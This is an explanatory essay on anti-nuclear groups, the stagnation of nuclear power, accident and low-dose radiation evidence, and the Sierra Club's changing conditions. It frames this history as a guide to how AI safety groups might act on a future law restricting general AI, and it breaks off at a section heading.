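# Anti-nuclear groups, the stagnation of nuclear power, and what they suggest about AI safety groups

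## The groups, the stagnation and the question for AI

Anti-nuclear groups are organisations that oppose nuclear power, nuclear weapons or both. Opposition to nuclear power began as local campaigns in the United States and had spread across Europe by the late 1970s. Many of the organisations from that time are still active. Over the past half-century, reactor construction nearly stopped in the United States and slowed sharply in much of Europe. How far the groups caused this is disputed. People who worry about artificial intelligence, some of whom want legal limits on the most capable systems, have become interested in this history. It is a rare example of what campaigners do in the decades after the thing they opposed has stopped growing.

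### How a reactor works, and what can go wrong

A nuclear power station boils water to generate electricity. When a neutron hits a uranium atom, the atom splits in two and gives off heat and more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The heat from this chain reaction turns water into pressurised steam, which spins a turbine that drives a generator. The fuel consists of ceramic pellets stacked in rods twelve feet long. Each pellet holds about as much energy as 150 gallons of oil, according to *Nuclear explained Nuclear power plants*, a guide from the US Energy Information Administration.

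Operators stop the chain reaction by pushing neutron-absorbing rods into the core, but the core keeps producing heat. The fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and go on releasing energy, called decay heat, so pumps have to keep water moving through the core long after shutdown. If the pumps fail, the water boils away and a meltdown begins, in which the uncovered fuel rods melt and hot fuel collects at the bottom of the steel vessel. In the worst case, as Scientific American's *What Happens During a Nuclear Meltdown?* explains, the fuel melts through the vessel and the barriers beyond it, and large amounts of radioactive material escape. Three accidents dominate the public argument: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011).

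Spent fuel is a slower problem, and it gives opponents of nuclear power a complaint that doesn't depend on accident statistics. It stays highly radioactive for tens of thousands of years, according to *Nuclear Waste Disposal*, an overview of US policy, and must be kept away from people for all of that time. The US planned to build a repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but licensing stopped in 2010 and nothing has replaced it. *Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2021), a report from Congress's auditing office, the GAO, counted about 86,000 tonnes at 75 sites. By then the government had paid reactor owners about $9 billion for storage because it could not take the fuel as promised. *Can U.S. Nuclear Waste Management Keep Up With the Nuclear Renaissance?*, from the think tank American Action Forum, gives a later count of more than 95,000 tonnes at 79 sites. When the think tank wrote, no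 country had a permanent repository in operation, though Finland's was in its final safety review.

### The stagnation in figures

From 1965 to 1974, American utilities and government agencies ordered 224 of the 259 power reactors that EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists for 1953 to 2003. They ordered 42 in 1973, four in 1975, and none from 1979 through 2003. They also cancelled 124 units, nearly half of the total, including 53 by the end of 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident.

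| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable reactors at year's end | Nuclear share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 15 | 0.6% |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 4.5% |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 | 9.0% |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 | 12.5% |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 | 12.6% |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 112 | 19.0% |
| 2003 | 0 | 0 | 104 | 19.8% |

Nuclear's share of electricity, shown in the last column, kept rising for more than a decade after orders ended, because reactors take years to build and those that had not been cancelled were still coming into service. After 1990 the number of reactors fell, but the share held at about a fifth because operators learned to keep their plants running. The capacity factor, which is actual output as a percentage of the maximum possible, rose from 66% in 1990 to 88% in 2003. "Stagnation" here therefore means a long period with few orders and many cancellations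 or closures. It doesn't imply a fall in nuclear electricity, which did not happen in the United States.

The U.S. fleet has grown old. EIA's *Nuclear explained U.S. nuclear industry* counts 94 operating reactors as of March 2026, with an average age of about 44 years. Only three have joined the grid this century, according to *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), an annual survey from GRS, a German nuclear safety institute: Watts Bar 2 in 2016, and Vogtle 3 and 4 in 2023 and 2024. Watts Bar 2 dated from the rush, and in 2003 EIA still listed it among three units whose construction had stopped indefinitely. Nuclear's share of U.S. electricity has slipped a little, from 19.6% in 2010 to 17% or 18% in 2025, depending on which EIA page one uses.

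France, by contrast, still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Its reactors produced 373.0 terawatt-hours in 2025 (one terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), or 68.1% of the country's generation, according to *BE 2025* from the grid operator RTE. But France also had a long gap in construction. Flamanville 3, connected to the grid at the end of 2024, was the first new French reactor since 1999. Work on it began in 2007 and was due to finish in 2012. Germany closed its last three reactors on 15 April 2023, completing a phase-out, a policy of closing existing reactors by a set date.

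Nuclear construction is now concentrated in China. The country has 64 operable reactors and 37 under construction, according to World Nuclear Association figures cited in *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (Buckton, 2026), though GRS counts only 29 under construction. Even so, nuclear power supplies just 5% of China's electricity, because the country's other electricity generation has grown so fast.

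The industry's World Nuclear Association reports in *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) that reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours that year. WISE International (2026), an anti-nuclear group, says 2025 continued a 25-year pattern of global stagnation and that China's nuclear share had been falling since 2021. Both are fair readings, because nuclear's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to 9% despite the record output.

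### Who the groups are

The organisations discussed here are all mission-driven groups, meaning non-profits that exist to advance a cause and rely on donations, grants or membership fees. The useful difference between them is how much of each group's cause concerns nuclear power.

Nuclear power is one subject among many for the broad environmental organisations. The Sierra Club began in 1892 as a society of Californian hikers and conservationists. Friends of the Earth was founded in 1969, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which works largely through lawsuits, in 1970. Greenpeace started with a voyage against a nuclear weapons test in Alaska in 1971, but became better known for its campaigns against whaling. Any of these organisations could stop campaigning on nuclear power and still have forests, rivers, pesticides and the climate to work on.

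Watchdogs follow the industry closely and argue with its regulators over technical detail. The best-known American example is the Union of Concerned Scientists, which grew out of a 1969 protest by scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its explainer on meltdowns, *Reactor Core Damage*, covers decay heat and the loss of cooling water much as an engineering course would. Such work has earned some respect from regulators. In 1992 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal licensing body, credited watchdog groups with pushing his agency in the right direction on safety. The word "watchdog" covers both groups that want reactors to run more safely and groups that want to get rid of them, such as Beyond Nuclear, a much smaller American organization.

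Peace organisations took up the issue of nuclear power after first opposing nuclear weapons. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament first drew crowds in 1958 with its marches to Aldermaston, where Britain designs its warheads. American doctors founded Physicians for Social Responsibility a few years later because they were alarmed by nuclear weapons and the fallout from testing them. People with that history see power reactors as related to nuclear weapons, so a good safety record may not address their objection.

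There were also local direct-action alliances, such as the Clamshell Alliance in New England, whose members occupied building sites. They drew much of the attention in the 1970s, but they are less useful for studying what an established organisation does over fifty years, because that requires a group with paid staff and an archive.

### The question for AI

A law could allow some kinds of AI and forbid others, and campaigners most often have in mind a line between tool AI and general AI. Tool AI does narrow tasks or answers people, without broad autonomy, like a program that reads X-rays or drafts a letter on request. General AI can do most kinds of intellectual work and can act on its own over long tasks, such as a month-long research project for a company. The boundary is blurry because the same model can answer a single question or work unattended for hours, depending on the software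 around it. Somebody would have to rule on the cases in between.

Somebody would also have to say when the law should end. A sensible restriction would include a lifting condition, a statement of what must be true before it ends, perhaps that developers can show that such systems stay under human control. To judge whether that condition had been met, legislators would ask for advice from people who know the subject. The AI safety groups (mission-driven groups that work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI) that had campaigned for the law would be among the most knowledgeable.

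By then such a group might get much of its income and standing from the restriction. Its donors gave to win or defend the law, and reporters call its staff because they defend it. If the group advises lifting the law and things go badly, people will remember who gave the advice. If it advises keeping the law for ten years too long, the harm falls on people who never learn what they missed, such as patients whose treatment nobody discovered. These incentives all favor keeping the law, and they can sway even sincere people.

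The companies on the other side arguably have an even greater conflict of interest, since they could earn enormous sums if the law were lifted. The safety groups' conflict of interest is therefore a reason to ask how groups in that position have behaved before, but not a reason to exclude them. Several writers on AI have looked to nuclear power for an answer, some citing it as a warning and others rejecting the comparison.

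### Four explanations for lasting opposition

Many of the groups that opposed nuclear power in the 1970s still oppose it. Their persistence alone is weak evidence for any explanation, because a group that had been right all along would have persisted too. Finding a motive doesn't settle the matter either, since an organisation can profit from a position that is true. Choosing between explanations requires observations that fit one better than the others.

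Perhaps the evidence still supports the opposition. Reactors may be as dangerous as the groups feared, or the worst possible accident may be so bad, and its likelihood so uncertain, that refusing the technology makes sense even if ordinary years go well. If reactors are as dangerous as feared, nuclear power should have a high rate of deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, counting both accidents and pollution. Scientists with no stake in the outcome should mostly share the groups' estimate of the danger, and the groups should have revised that estimate up or down as results came in. It would be hard to explain in this way why a group kept repeating a casualty figure long after researchers had revised it. The possibility of a rare catastrophe is harder to test, because decades without one are compatible with it.

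A group may also have other reasons for its position. A person can accept that reactors are safe and still oppose them because they are too expensive or too slow to build, because their waste has nowhere to go, or because they spread the means to make weapons. A group that sincerely holds such reasons should have stated them early, and should soften its position where they don't apply. This is easiest to test with cost, because the expense of building new reactors is a poor argument for shutting one that its owner has already paid for. A group that objects mainly to cost should therefore treat new and existing plants differently. It would be suspicious if a group kept changing its main reason, for example by emphasizing cost just as the safety argument weakened. Even that wouldn't prove insincerity, since costs can really change.

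The financial explanation is that groups keep opposing nuclear power because doing so brings in money. Sociologists call it goal displacement when an organisation comes to serve its own survival instead of its founding aim. If this were the main cause, nuclear power should feature heavily in appeals to donors, and income should jump after accidents. Single-issue groups should hold out longest because they have no other source of income, while broad environmental organisations should find it easier to change. Groups that softened their position should have lost supporters, and former staff should remember people worrying about such losses. Gifts from businesses that compete with reactors would also be relevant. If nuclear campaigns brought in only a small share of a group's budget, this explanation would be doubtful for that group, regardless of the other evidence.

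An explanation based on identity doesn't depend on money. Psychologists use the term identity-protective cognition for the tendency to judge evidence by whether accepting it would set one apart from one's own group. A young activist of 1977 may have met her friends, and possibly her husband, while protesting at a building site, and accepting mortality rates that favour nuclear power could distance her from them. If this explanation is right, views of nuclear risk should follow political and cultural loyalties more closely than knowledge of the subject. Better-informed people might even disagree more sharply, because they are better at defending their side. Unpaid members should be as hard to persuade as salaried directors. Views should change when a trusted insider makes the case, or when a younger generation arrives for whom the old fights mean little.

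The four explanations can all be partly true, even of one organisation or one person. Money and identity are especially hard to separate, because people donate to causes they identify with, so a director who fears losing donors is in effect responding to their identity rather than her own. Comparing volunteers with staff can help, because volunteers have no salary to protect. If they resist new evidence as firmly as the staff do, money is probably not the main reason for the resistance. Researchers can also ask the groups and individuals who did change their minds what they lost, in income or in friends.

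## What accident and health studies show about nuclear safety

The dates matter because it would be unfair to blame a group for ignoring evidence that didn't exist yet. In 1970 no commercial reactor had had an accident that harmed the public, so anyone estimating the effects of a serious accident had to rely on calculations.

### Estimates made before the accidents

Some of the most frightening early estimates came from the government. In the 1950s, when Congress was deciding how far to limit reactor owners' liability for accidents, one of its committees asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated the industry, to estimate the worst case. The AEC's 1957 report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740, considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, small by later standards.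 According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear magazine, the hypothetical reactor was 30 miles upwind of a city, and its fallout could contaminate up to 150,000 square miles. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts the toll at up to 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries.

The AEC called such an accident extremely unlikely, but it had little operating experience from which to calculate a probability. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the AEC's judgement came from a poll of experts. A 1965 update raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths. The AEC withheld that figure until 1973, which hurt its credibility.

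John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory in California, worried about radiation from reactors that were working normally. From 1969, they argued that if every American received the average dose that federal rules then allowed, 1.7 millisieverts a year, about 16,000 more people would die of cancer annually. They later doubled their estimate to 32,000. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm. Americans receive about 6 a year, roughly half from nature and half from medical scans, according to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025).

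Gofman and Tamplin overestimated the risk per unit of dose, but not wildly. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that the same exposure would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. If Gofman and Tamplin meant their figure as a forecast, their main mistake was assuming too high a dose. Living within a few miles of a nuclear plant adds about 0.001 millisieverts a year, according to Reason, which is 1,700 times less than the limit they used. At that dose, their highest estimate falls to about 19 deaths a year, even assuming the entire population lives beside a reactor.

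In October 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, issued the first full probabilistic risk assessment of reactors. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the chains of failures that could lead to a meltdown, gave each failure a probability and multiplied the probabilities along each chain. They estimated about one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. In its summary, the NRC claimed that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 reactors to kill large numbers of people.

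That comparison counted only people who would die soon after an accident. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a critic of the industry, points out that the study's worst case had 3,300 such deaths and another 45,000 from cancer over the following decades. So the comparison left out more than nine-tenths of the deaths in the worst case. In 1978 a review panel appointed by the NRC praised Rasmussen's method but found that he had greatly understated the uncertainty in his estimates. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island.

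The operating record doesn't fully support either side. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the three big accidents melted five cores, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen studied American designs, so this is a rough check, but meltdowns look more common than he thought. However, none of the accidents killed nearly as many people quickly as the worst cases in earlier estimates. About 30 people died within months of the Chernobyl accident, compared with 3,300 or more in the worst cases estimated in 1957, 1965 and 1975. These figures exclude later deaths from cancer, the number of which is much more disputed.

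### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and about half the core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactive material. The two million people living within 50 miles received an average dose of about 0.01 millisieverts, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident judged mental distress to be its main health effect.

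Researchers at Columbia University compared cancer rates across small areas within ten miles of the Three Mile Island plant and found no convincing link to the estimated path of the release. In 1997, Steven Wing of the University of North Carolina reanalysed their data, arguing that the official dose estimates were too low, and found that lung cancer and leukaemia rose with exposure. The best later evidence is a University of Pittsburgh study that followed 32,135 people from 1979 to 1998. All had lived within five miles of the plant, and they died of cancer at about the same rate as the surrounding population. A few cancers showed a trend with dose, but there was no consistent pattern. Some cancers can take more than twenty years to develop, and a study of this size could miss a very small effect, but it would have detected a large one.

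The 1986 Chernobyl accident was far worse. A reactor without a Western-style containment building exploded and burned for about ten days. Two workers died in the explosion or within hours, and acute radiation sickness killed 28 more people within months. Children drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on radiation, counted about 20,000 thyroid cancers up to 2015 among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident, and attributed roughly a quarter of them to radiation. Most patients survive this cancer, and by 2005 doctors had recorded 15 deaths from it.

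The dispute is over other cancers, which nobody can count directly. Researchers project them with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. A common estimate is a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert (1,000 millisieverts). If 500 million Europeans each receive half a millisievert, each person's risk rises by 1 in 40,000, and the model predicts 12,500 deaths. No study could detect those deaths, because about one American in five dies of a solid cancer anyway, according to figures the NRC cites. The prediction therefore depends on the model and on how many people researchers include.

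| Projection | People included | Projected cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum (UN agencies and three governments), 2005 | 600,000 most exposed | up to 4,000 |
| World Health Organization, 2006 | about 7 million in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine | about 9,000 |
| International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), 2006 | about 570 million in Europe, to 2065 | 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) |
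| TORCH, a report for a Green member of the European Parliament, 2006 | the whole world | 30,000 to 60,000 |

All four use essentially the same model, so the differences are smaller than they look. The Forum's critics had a fair complaint, because many newspapers reported its estimate of 4,000 as the total when it covered only the most exposed people. TORCH reached its upper figure by counting everyone and doubling the usual risk per unit of dose.

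Greenpeace published two higher totals in 2006. One was 93,000 fatal cancers, extrapolated from Belarusian cancer statistics. The other was 200,000 extra deaths in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine between 1990 and 2004, based on comparisons of death rates in more and less contaminated regions. A 2009 book by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues used similar comparisons to reach 985,000 deaths worldwide. But the Soviet Union collapsed during this period, and drinking, poverty and failing hospitals shortened lives across the region, even in places with hardly any fallout. Without individual doses, such comparisons can't separate these causes from radiation, and radiation specialists have mostly rejected the results.

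At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling pumps, and three cores melted. The earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 people, but nobody died of acute radiation sickness. UNSCEAR reported in 2014 and 2021 that it had found no health effects among residents that it could attribute to radiation and expected none large enough to detect. Mass screening found many thyroid cancers in children. UNSCEAR attributes the number found to sensitive ultrasound scans, which pick up tumours doctors would otherwise have missed, though some epidemiologists disagree. The Japanese government has accepted one plant worker's death from lung cancer as related to radiation.

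The evacuation did much more harm than the radiation. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and dozens of patients from a single hospital died during the move or soon after it. Fukushima prefecture attributes more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, such as interrupted medical care and long stays in shelters. Some of the dead had fled the tsunami rather than the reactors, so this total is an upper limit on deaths from the nuclear evacuation. Most of these deaths should still count as harm from nuclear power, since people would not have had to leave if the plant had stayed intact. But they are weak evidence about the danger of radiation at the doses people received, and a more selective evacuation might have prevented many of them.

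### Deaths per terawatt-hour

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* counts deaths from accidents and air pollution, and gives 25 per terawatt-hour for coal, 18 for oil, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear, or one death for every 33 terawatt-hours of nuclear power. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so it would take about four years to produce 33.

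The nuclear rate needs checking because Chernobyl accounts for most of the deaths in any honest total. Since 1986 the world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours (forty years at about 2,500 a year). At 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, that implies about 3,000 deaths, so the rate can't include all the cancers that even the Chernobyl Forum projected. The last three rows of the table add larger tolls to the current rate. The 60,000 from TORCH is the highest projection based on estimated doses. The other two rows show how wrong the usual figures would have to be.

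| Electricity source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per year for 7.9 terawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | 198 |
| Oil | 18 | 142 |
| Gas | 3 | 24 |
| Nuclear, current rate | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Nuclear, plus 60,000 Chernobyl deaths | 0.6 | 5 |
| Nuclear, plus 200,000 Chernobyl deaths | 2.0 | 16 |
| Nuclear, plus 985,000 Chernobyl deaths | 9.9 | 78 |

Nuclear power's death rate is well below that of gas if Chernobyl caused 60,000 deaths, and somewhat below it if Chernobyl caused 200,000. Only Yablokov's total puts nuclear power above gas, and even then coal is more than twice as deadly as nuclear power. The fossil fuel rates come from a 2007 paper by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, according to Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2026), and a modern plant with good filters should cause fewer deaths. But coal's death rate would have to fall to about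 one-fortieth of its current level to match nuclear power's, even with 60,000 Chernobyl deaths included. The rates also leave out deaths from climate change, as Canary Media's *Chart* notes, so they understate the harm from coal and gas.

Wind and solar have death rates about as low as nuclear power's. Opponents who wanted to replace reactors with wind farms were therefore proposing an alternative that was about as safe, provided the wind farms were actually built.

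### Small doses: workers and neighbours

The best evidence on small doses of radiation comes from people who wore radiation badges at work. INWORKS, a study coordinated by IARC, pools records of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* reports that the rate of death from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. (For the radiation most workers are exposed to, a gray is about 1,000 millisieverts.) Leaving out lung cancer lowered the estimate only to 46%, which suggests that smoking doesn't explain most of the increase.

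Many scientists had expected radiation to do less harm when people receive it slowly. The INWORKS researchers found no sign of this for solid cancers, according to the BMJ Group's *Findings should inform rules on workplace protection from low-dose radiation, say researchers* (2023). In *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (2018), Haylock, Gillies and colleagues followed 167,003 British workers for an average of 32 years. They also found that cancer risk rose with dose, but the increase of 28% per sievert was smaller than in INWORKS.

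The evidence on this question now supports the critics of nuclear power more than it used to, but the effect on any one person is small. At the INWORKS rate, a worker who accumulates 20 millisieverts over a career faces about a 1% relative increase in the risk of dying from solid cancer, from roughly 20% to 20.2%. Living beside a normally operating plant for fifty years would add about 0.05 millisieverts, 1/400 of that dose.

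Two recent American studies, by contrast, linked living near a nuclear plant to more cancer cases and deaths. *Residential proximity to nuclear power plants and cancer incidence in Massachusetts, USA* (Alwadi, Evans and colleagues, 2025) compared cancer rates by postal code, adjusting for smoking, income, air pollution and other factors. It estimated that women aged 65 to 74 living two kilometres from a plant had twice the normal risk of cancer, and attributed 20,618 cases in the state between 2000 and 2018 to living near a plant. *National analysis of cancer mortality and proximity to nuclear power plants* (Alwadi, Alahmad and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to counties across the country and attributed 115,586 cancer deaths over the same years to living near a plant, with a range of about 57,000 to 173,000.

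The study deserves careful examination because the national figure, if correct, would contradict the table above. American reactors produced about 15,000 terawatt-hours in those 19 years, which gives 7.7 deaths per terawatt-hour, more than double the rate for gas.

Neither study measured radiation. Each scored places by their distance from every plant within a set range, which was 200 kilometres in the national study. The formula for attributed deaths also assumes that living near a plant causes the cancers. Alwadi and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they cannot establish cause. Science Media Centre Spain's *Counties in the United States near operating nuclear power plants* collected responses from three specialists, all sceptical. Amy Berrington de Gonzalez, a cancer epidemiologist who declares no conflicts of interest, objects that radiation usually does more harm to people exposed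 young, whereas these risks were concentrated among older people. Richard Wakeford, who serves on international radiation bodies, recalls an earlier county study in which radon gas seemed to protect people from lung cancer because county averages had failed to capture the effect of smoking.

The biggest problem is the size of the effect. At the INWORKS rate, a dose of about 1,900 millisieverts would double a person's risk of dying from solid cancer. That is nearly 40,000 times what a neighbour receives from a plant in fifty years. Either the monitoring is wrong by a factor of tens of thousands, or places near plants differ in some way other than radiation. Alwadi replies, in an article from Harvard Griffin GSAS, that a real cause would be expected to produce such consistent results. But an overlooked difference between places near plants and places far away would produce them too.

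A German study is harder to dismiss because it compared individual children and their home addresses. It found that children under five living within five kilometres of a plant had 2.2 times the usual risk of leukaemia, according to a review by Alwadi and colleagues. However, the result rested on only 37 cases near plants in 24 years. The known radiation doses are again far too small to explain the increase, a British study found no such pattern, and nobody has identified the cause.

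### The American dispute over the linear model

Opponents of the linear no-threshold model say it makes reactors expensive for no benefit. The NRC has long required plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a rule known as ALARA, even when doses are below the legal limits. The rule follows from the model, which holds that every dose carries some risk, so every reduction helps. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and the rule. Two months later, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory argued that studies had generally not shown significant harm below 100 millisieverts received slowly. They proposed raising the public limit from 1 millisievert a year to 5, as Reason reports.

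The NRC gave the White House only part of what it wanted. Its proposed rule of July 2026 drops ALARA but keeps the linear model as the most appropriate basis for protection (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). The NRC also concluded that the evidence doesn't support setting a dose below which radiation is safe, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). The president had pressed the NRC to find the model unsound, so it had every reason to do so if it could. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants more reactors built, also supports keeping the model (McGuire, writing for the Alliance).

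The remaining dispute is mostly about when to stop reducing doses. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey said that ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") was a fair idea but that nobody agrees on what is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists fears that companies will lose their incentive to protect workers. The NRC suggests a cost test of $5,200 for each person-rem avoided, where a person-rem is 10 millisieverts to one person. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that is about $10 million per life saved, which is normal in American regulation. This calculation depends on the linear model.

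The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year, though it did not put a dollar value on every benefit. The public could comment until 31 August 2026, and the rule could take effect in early 2027.

Because of the model, opponents of nuclear power can truthfully say that regulators recognise no safe dose of radiation, but the model also predicts a very low risk for people who live near a normally operating plant.

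### What death rates leave out

Deaths per terawatt-hour describe the past, and a few accidents account for most of the nuclear figure. Worse accidents are possible. In 1982, Sandia National Laboratories estimated for the NRC that an accident at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania could cause up to 19,000 early deaths, according to figures reproduced by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility. Even an accident on the scale of Rasmussen's worst case, with about 48,000 deaths, would raise the rate since 1986 to only about 0.5, and it would take six such accidents to match gas. That may not reassure someone who minds a single disaster more than the same number of deaths spread over decades of air pollution, and this preference isn't a factual error.

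Death rates also leave out people who survive but lose their homes. The Soviet authorities and their successors moved about 350,000 people away from the land around Chernobyl, and parts of it will remain off limits for generations. An NRC report on the social costs of severe accidents looked for areas where the usual measures don't reflect what people lose. A town that nobody can return to is one example. Coal also ruins land, though usually more slowly.

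Spent fuel has killed almost nobody so far, but it has existed for only a tiny part of the time it must be kept away from people. The link to weapons is even harder to express as a death rate. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Nobody can say how many deaths per terawatt-hour to add for a slightly higher chance of nuclear war, so the table can't settle the peace organisations' objection.

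War can also endanger the reactors themselves. Russian troops captured the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine in March 2022, and fighting has repeatedly cut the outside power that its cooling pumps need. Rasmussen's calculations covered equipment failure and human error but not deliberate attack.

### When the evidence changed

The first claim to fail was that normally operating reactors would cause thousands of cancer deaths a year. By the mid-1970s it was reasonably clear that plants gave the public far smaller doses than Gofman and Tamplin had assumed. In 1991 the National Cancer Institute reported no general increase in cancer deaths in 107 American counties with or near nuclear facilities. The two recent studies again raise the question of why cancer rates differ around plants, but they don't show that radiation is responsible.

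Before 1979, it was reasonable to believe that any meltdown would kill thousands. Three Mile Island showed that a containment building could prevent such a disaster, and the main studies of people living nearby had appeared by the early 2000s. Chernobyl gave people good reason to be afraid again in 1986. Soviet secrecy and slow-growing cancers hid the outcome, so for perhaps fifteen years a careful person could expect a death toll in the hundreds of thousands. Projections from 2005 and 2006 made that expectation much harder to defend, and no evidence since then has made it more plausible.

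Some reassuring claims also failed. Three Mile Island discredited the idea that a serious accident was too unlikely to plan for, and Fukushima did so again in a rich country with experienced engineers. INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers, weakened the claim that small doses of radiation are harmless.

The comparison with fossil fuels had become difficult to dispute by 2007, when Markandya and Wilkinson published death rates for nuclear power and fossil fuels in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. From about then, groups that called nuclear power more deadly than coal or gas were contradicting the best available evidence, but they could still object to nuclear waste, weapons or the small chance of a much worse accident without doing so.

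## What the groups said about nuclear power, 1966 to 2026

A group that opposed nuclear power in 1975 and still opposes it may have kept its old reasons or found new ones. Statements made at the time are the best way to tell, because people who explain decades later why they joined a campaign tend to remember the reasons they hold now. A resolution from the time shows what the group was willing to endorse, though not always its motives. The important details in each statement are the conclusion, the reasons and any condition under which the group would drop its opposition. By 2026 a group could have kept its position for the same reasons, kept it for new reasons, accepted nuclear power conditionally, or reversed its position.

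### How the Sierra Club came to oppose reactors

The Sierra Club has one of the longest records on nuclear power, and near the start of it the Club was helping a utility find a site for a nuclear plant. In the early 1960s the northern California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) expected to build reactors at seven to ten new sites, mostly on the coast because they needed seawater for cooling. One was Bodega Bay, fifty miles north of San Francisco. David Pesonen, a law student and part-time editor for the Club, led the opposition there and wrote a booklet criticising both the site and nuclear power, according to FoundSF's *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985*. David Brower, the Club's executive director, shared Pesonen's worries about safety, but the board would not fight the plant over safety.

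PG&E then bought land for a plant in the Nipomo Dunes, further south, which the Club wanted to preserve. The Club asked the company to look elsewhere, and the Club's president, William Siri, worked closely with PG&E on the search. The Sierra Club (1967) later told its members that PG&E had settled in the spring of 1966 on Diablo Canyon, a piece of private ranch land up the coast. On 7 May 1966 the Club's board voted 9 to 1 for a resolution that reaffirmed its wish to save the dunes and accepted Diablo Canyon as the alternative. Members upheld the decision in a referendum the next year by about two to one.

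Brower and his allies fought the decision anyway. Much of the quarrel was about whether the Club should have traded away one stretch of wild coast to save another, so a leading opponent of the plant in the 1960s could have had no settled view of reactors. Brower lost the wider struggle for control of the Club, resigned in 1969 and founded Friends of the Earth the same year. The new organisation opposed nuclear power early on, while the Club did not adopt a general policy on it until the 1970s.

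### The 1974 conditions

In its first nuclear resolutions, the Club asked for changes to reactors rather than an end to them. In October 1972 its directors wanted some water-cooled plants to run at lower power until researchers had finished studying their safety margins. They also wanted Congress to repeal the Price-Anderson Act's limits on liability, so that the industry would pay for its own accidents.

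In December 1974 the Sierra Club's directors went further and opposed all new power reactors "pending" certain conditions. *Nuclear Power*, the current text of the policy, lists two. First, the "significant safety problems" in operating reactors, disposing of spent fuel and keeping nuclear material out of weapons must be resolved. Second, there must be adequate regulation to ensure this. The 1974 resolution was therefore closer to a moratorium than to a permanent rejection.

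An older copy of the resolution, reproduced in Animated Software's *Analysis of SC Director's statements, 1974 and 1987*, lists another condition before these two. The Club also wanted national and global policies to curb "energy over-use and unnecessary economic growth". If someone had invented a perfectly safe reactor in 1975, the Club would still have opposed it until governments adopted such policies. This suggests that some directors objected to abundant energy as well as to the dangers of nuclear power. The condition is missing from the text as the Club amended it in September 2016.

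The two surviving conditions are reasonable, but nobody could say when they had been met, because the directors didn't define "significant" or "adequate", name anyone to judge, or set a date for looking again. The question of whether regulation was adequate came up almost at once. Congress had already voted to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, and the NRC opened in January 1975, a month after the Club's vote. A purely regulatory agency was a large part of what critics had been asking for, but it may still not have been adequate, and the Club had left itself free to decide either way. In 1980 the Club asked for commissioners and staff with no past commitment to the industry, which an outsider could at least check.

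### From "pending" to "unequivocally opposed"

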